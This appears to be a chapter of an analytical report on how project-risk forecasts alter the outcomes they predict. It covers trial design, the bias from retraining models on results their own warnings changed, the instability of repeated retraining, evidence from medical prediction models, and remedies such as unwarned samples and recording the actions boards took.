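The hospital result is not a good guide to the size of the effect in projects. A doctor who receives an alert can order tests or move the patient to intensive care within hours, and medicine has tested many of those treatments. A board that receives a warning may wait weeks for its next meeting, and then has to choose between remedies that nobody has tested in a trial. People involved in a project may also read the warning and resign or raise their prices, which patients don't do. The order of events in the trial should still apply to projects. If a project warning works,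 the authority should be able to identify something that people did differently soon afterwards, and to see most of the benefit in the projects where they did it.

Sample size is a harder obstacle. Wisconsin had 215,000 pupils, but fewer than 2,000 were close enough to the threshold, too few to distinguish a useful effect from no effect. No government has as many projects as Wisconsin had pupils, so a threshold comparison on Hong Kong's red flags would include too few projects to detect a useful effect.

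A trial on the amber flags would be more practical. Department heads can hardly give all 250 amber projects a serious review at once, so the bureau could draw lots to decide which 125 they review first. Cost growth over the following year would be a better measure of the result than the number of overruns. If one in ten amber projects normally goes over budget and the reviews cut that to one in twenty, the difference would be 5 percentage points with a margin of error of about 6.5, so the bureau would probably miss a real improvement by counting overruns.

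## Retraining on results the forecasts have altered

A forecasting model goes out of date as suppliers, prices and technology change, so its developers retrain it on more recent projects. But once boards start acting on the forecasts, recent projects no longer show what happens without a warning. A developer who overlooks this will build the effects of the old warnings into the new risk estimates.

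### What goes into the new training data

Rescues make risky projects look safer than they are. When the authority announces a 60% risk of failure for each of a hundred projects like the records system, rescues reduce the number that fail to 36. A model trained on those results predicts a 36% risk for the next such project, although its risk without a warning is still 60%.

When a model with many inputs is retrained on results that its warnings changed, it underestimates the risk from the inputs that set off those warnings. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a risk score that links a drug to emergency hospital admissions. Doctors see the score and take patients off the drug, so fewer of those patients end up in hospital. If an analyst then refits the score to the original prescriptions and the later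 admissions, the drug looks safer than it is. Similarly, if boards replace a supplier whenever two deliveries are four months late, a retrained model may treat late deliveries as harmless.

Cancellations can distort the estimated failure rate in either direction. Suppose 60 of 100 projects would fail without a warning, and boards cancel 30 of the 100. If they choose at random, about 42 of the other 70 fail. Counting cancellations as failures then gives a rate of 72%, while leaving them out gives the correct 60%. But if the boards cancel only projects that would have failed, 30 of the other 70 fail, so counting the cancellations gives the correct 60% and leaving them out gives 43%. Nobody knows which cancelled projects would have failed, so neither rule is reliable.

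Counting cancellations as failures can also make the forecasts rise with each retraining, even when the projects are no riskier. If 60% of projects would fail without any cancellations, and boards cancel at random with a probability of half the announced risk, announcing 60% leads to a recorded failure rate of 72%. Announcing 72% leads to 74.4%, and further retraining settles at 75%. The extra 15 points are projects that would have succeeded if the boards had not cancelled them.

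Larger budgets also affect the cost data used to set later budgets. Suppose a project costs 138 on a budget of 100, and every extra 10 in the budget adds 2 to spending. A planner who sets each new budget at the last project's final cost will approve 138, then 145.6, then 147.1, and eventually 147.5. The budgets become accurate, but the same work now costs 9.5 more than it did on the budget of 100.

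Abdel-Hamid studied this kind of waste in the second experiment of his 1990 paper, using the same NASA project as the first. The real project's 2,200 man-days included avoidable effort, because managers discovered only gradually how large the software was. They kept to the schedule for most of the project, then hired heavily near the end. An estimator who copied 2,200 man-days into a database would carry the extra effort from that late hiring into the next project's estimate.

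Abdel-Hamid simulated the project again with its true size known from the start. He held the planned schedule at 380 days and lowered the initial labour estimate in steps. The project used less labour as the estimate fell from the raw figure of 2,200 man-days to 1,900, where the saving was 234 man-days, or 10.6%. Below 1,900, labour use rose again because managers started with too few people and had to hire late. With the full 2,200, staff used the surplus on slack time and features of little value.

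The 10.6% figure comes from one simulated project and covers only labour, so it can't be used as a discount for other projects. It is still a good reason to record known causes of waste next to the final cost. If the database holds only the total of 2,200 man-days, a similar project that is given 2,200 man-days and spends them will seem to confirm the estimate.

### Repeated retraining

Suppose the authority retrains after every batch of projects and announces whatever failure rate it last observed. The result depends on how strongly boards respond:

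- **Gentle response.** This is the records project, with the response curve g(p) = 0.6 − 0.4p.
- **Strong response.** The unwarned risk is 90% and a rescue cuts it to 10%. The boards' chance of paying for a rescue is one and a half times the announced risk, up to certainty. The curve is g(p) = 0.9 − 1.2p for forecasts up to 67%.
- **50% cut-off.** One board rescues every project with a forecast of 50% or more, which cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

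| Forecast | Gentle response | Strong response | 50% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 60% | 45% | 60% |
| After one retraining | 36% | 36% | 20% |
| After two | 45.6% | 46.8% | 60% |
| After three | 41.8% | 33.8% | 20% |
| After four | 43.3% | 49.4% | 60% |
| Eventually | 42.9% | 10% and 78% in turn | 20% and 60% in turn |

With the gentle response, each retraining overshoots the self-consistent forecast of 42.9%, but the gap between the forecast and that value shrinks to 0.4 times its previous size. With the strong response, the self-consistent forecast is 40.9%, and the gap grows by a fifth with each retraining. The swings keep widening until the forecasts are so high that every board pays for a rescue.

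Perdomo and colleagues proved in their 2020 paper that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity of the data, ε, is the furthest the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit. γ is a lower limit on how sharply the model's loss, or error, curves upwards around its lowest point, and β is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes as the settings or the data change. A large γ keeps the retrained model close to the best fit, while a large ε or β lets a small change in one model cause a large change in the next.

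For a single announced chance p and a result y, the Brier loss is (p − y)² and its slope is 2(p − y). The slope changes by 2 for each unit change in p or y, so γ and β are both 2 and γ/β is 1. Only the failure rate in the data can change, so ε is the steepest slope of the response curve, ignoring its sign. Retraining is therefore certain to converge if ε is less than 1. The gentle curve meets this condition, with an ε of 0.4, but the strong curve does not, with an ε of 1.2. A cut-off also fails the condition because it produces a jump, which is steeper than any slope.

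Retraining may still converge when the curve breaks the condition somewhere. Liley and colleagues looked at the slope at the self-consistent forecast, for cases where a higher forecast brings more help. If the curve falls there with a slope of −1 or steeper, then unless retraining starts exactly at that forecast, it never settles and ends up alternating between two values.

Retraining can also make the effects of a faulty forecast permanent. In the earlier example, funders left if the announced risk reached 50%, which raised the real risk from 30% to 95%. If a fault in the first model produces a forecast of 60%, the funders leave, 95% of the projects fail, and the retrained model forecasts 95% from then on. If the first forecast had been 40%, the funders would have stayed, and the retrained model would have forecast 30%.

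Real sequences would be slower and noisier than these. An authority that waits for thirty-month projects to finish before each retraining needs ten years to retrain four times. If each batch has only a dozen projects, chance alone will typically shift the observed rate by about 14 percentage points, so even the gentle sequence would keep fluctuating around 43%.

### How retraining can withdraw the help

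Once the forecast for the records project has settled near 43%, an auditor will find it well calibrated. But 43% is the average failure rate across both the projects that boards rescued and those they left alone.

Suppose a new manager takes 43% to be the risk of carrying on with the present plan, and sends help only to projects at 50% or above. None of the hundred projects qualifies, so the help stops and the risk returns to 60%. Failures rise from 43 to 60, and the total cost of failures and rescues rises from 493 million euros to 600 million. The manager's rule and the arithmetic behind the forecast were both reasonable, but nobody had told the manager that the 43% figure depended on the help.

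If the manager keeps the cut-off, the next retraining restores the 60% forecast and every project gets a rescue. The failure rate then drops to 20%, so the following retraining lowers the forecast below the cut-off and the manager stops the rescues again.

Liley and colleagues compare this to vaccination against influenza. A high risk leads to widespread vaccination, the vaccine keeps infections low, and a later assessment based on those low numbers makes the vaccine look unnecessary. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a more specific danger with a score for pre-eclampsia, a pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. Doctors use the score to decide who should take aspirin, which lowers the risk. If analysts refit the score to data from women who took aspirin because of it, they could badly underestimate the risk for the next women with the same signs.

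Retraining can also reduce help when there is no cut-off score for giving it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give the example of a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated. If doctors treat in proportion to the score, the score might settle at about 30% with retraining, and the patient would then get milder treatment than the untreated risk warrants.

### Evidence from medicine

Lenert and colleagues (2019) warned that models that predict patients' outcomes could become "victims of their own success". The better the model and the treatment work, the faster the model seems to deteriorate, because patients with the warning signs stop having the predicted outcome. Lenert and colleagues concluded that refitting is not always the best response, and recommended modelling the treatment together with the outcome.

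Vaid, Nadkarni and others later ran a simulation using 130,000 intensive care admissions to estimate the size of the problem. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises the results. Each model was set to flag 90% of the patients who died, and the main measure was specificity, which here means the share of survivors the model did not flag.

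In one scenario, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. In another, a death model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when it was built after hospitals had started using a model that warned of kidney injury. When doctors acted on both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. The ranges are wide because the researchers varied how often doctors followed the warnings and how well the treatments worked.

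The kidney scenario applies to an authority that installs a cost warning and later trains a delay model on the same projects. The new model's training data would already contain the effects of the cost warnings. According to Medical Xpress (2023), Vaid called this a "model-eat-model world" and said the findings also apply outside health care.

Field evidence is harder to interpret. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites a model used nationally by the US Veterans Health Administration, whose alarms were correct less often over time. Successful treatment would produce that pattern, but so would a model becoming outdated. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) cites a study that followed four models through 1.83 million records over two and a half years. Their accuracy declined gradually, which the study attributed to changes in the patients.

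*Real world deployment of a pancreatic cancer risk model* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found retraining essential for maintaining the model's performance, so an authority that never retrains will also have a problem. A fall in accuracy cannot by itself show whether the projects have changed or the warnings are working. It helps to check whether the fall is concentrated among projects where somebody acted on a warning. If the forecasts are just as wrong for projects where nobody acted, the more likely explanation is that the projects have changed since the model was trained.

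### Changing the world and learning from it

Even a careful developer can learn less from projects that have reacted to forecasts. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) studied how well a model trained on people who reacted to its predictions will work for people it has not seen. They proved upper limits on the extra error, which generally rise with the share of people whose data change in response. A forecaster who changes many results can therefore generally offer only a weaker guarantee about the next case.

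Rodemann and colleagues illustrated this with German employment records, because job centres may use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had a change in their records within 14 days. Treating those changes as reactions to a model, they calculated with 95% confidence that a retrained model's error on new people would exceed its training error by at most about 0.3. On the scale they used, guessing 50% for everybody gives an error of 0.69. Ordinary sampling accounted for only 0.01 of the 0.3, and the changed records accounted for the rest.

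A second calculation simulated sending between 1% and 50% of job seekers to training that always worked. The limit rose as more people received training.

These figures are worst cases, and the real errors could be much smaller. The worst case is also rather strange, because people in the training sample behave as the model predicts while everyone else does the opposite. For projects, this would mean that boards in a pilot department gave up on every project with a bad forecast, and then boards in the national launch rescued all such projects.

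Rodemann and colleagues advise continuing to use the first model for new cases and using the altered data to estimate how strongly people react. For the records project, the authority would keep the 60% forecast and infer from the observed 36% failure rate that the warnings lowered the risk by 24 percentage points. But the proofs cover only changes that the predictions cause. If new software makes all records projects safer, the first model will be wrong even if the authority has measured the reaction well.

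### Choosing a remedy

The table shows what each approach would give after the first hundred projects, of which 36 failed.

| Approach | Next forecast | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on all results | 36% | Boards may withdraw the help |
| Retrain on an unwarned sample | 60% | Some projects get no warning |
| Record the action and model the risk for each | 60% without a rescue, 20% with one | Misleading if boards rescued the riskier projects |
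| Retrain less often | 60% for longer, then 36% | The model ages in the meantime |
| Retire the model | None | Useful warnings stop |

An unwarned sample gives the most trustworthy data. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues compared retraining on such a sample with never updating the model and with updating it on everyone. They proved, under some simplifying assumptions, that the sample's total cost grows with the population to the power of two-thirds. If forecasts stay biased, the cost grows in proportion to the population. In a portfolio eight times as large, the sample's cost would be about four times as high and that of biased forecasts eight times as high, so the sample is better suited to large portfolios.

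Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' scheme withholds scores only from cases shortly before each update, so all other cases get a forecast. An authority whose projects take thirty months would have to withhold scores from a batch of projects thirty months before it planned to retrain. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also reject training on cases that received a score but no treatment. Boards may have left those projects alone because they looked likely to recover.

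**Recording the action** is much less burdensome. In the first hundred projects, boards rescued 60, of which 12 failed, and left 40 alone, of which 24 failed. A model that includes the action estimates a 20% failure rate with rescue and 60% without, and these estimates will not change just because the next batch has fewer rescues. Like any correction from logs, the method works only if the log records why the boards chose those 60. For most organisations this is probably the best default, with a small sealed sample as a check where the portfolio is large enough.

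A developer can also leave the old help in place and add to it, which Liley and colleagues call successive adjuvancy. The first model still triggers the usual rescues, and the retrained model estimates the risk that remains after them. The 36% is then correct, and boards use it only to decide on extra help. But the cost may grow with every round, and in some of Liley and colleagues' simulations the scores became chaotic.

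Retraining less often only delays the same sequence. Moving the forecast part of the way towards the latest result is a better way to reduce the swings. With the strong response, a first forecast of 45% leads to a failure rate of 36%. Moving the forecast halfway gives 40.5%, the next step gives just under 41%, and the forecast stays there. Small steps work here because the boards respond to a higher forecast in ways that lower the failure rate. They would not help if a rise in the forecast raised the failure rate by more than the forecast itself rose. Small steps also lead to the self-consistent figure, so they suit the treasurer's model better than the board's.

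Vaid and colleagues recommended simulating the updating plan at each site before using it. An authority can do this roughly in a spreadsheet by guessing the response curve and running a few rounds of updates. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a developer who knows the reaction well enough to simulate it can retrain repeatedly without exposing anyone to the intermediate models.

**Retiring the model** makes sense when retraining can no longer repair it or when practice has changed. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) describes every model as having an expiry date, usually unstated. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (2025) likewise predicts that changes in clinical practice will make some models obsolete. If the authority starts including a specialist team in every records project from the first month, the old 60% figure describes a choice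 boards no longer face. The authority can then drop the model but must keep the team, because the low failure rate depends on the team.

If the authority withholds the new model's forecasts but keeps sending the old model's warnings, the results will show only how projects do with the old warnings. To test the new model's estimate of how likely a project is to fail without a warning, the authority has to withhold the old warnings too, at least from the projects in the test.
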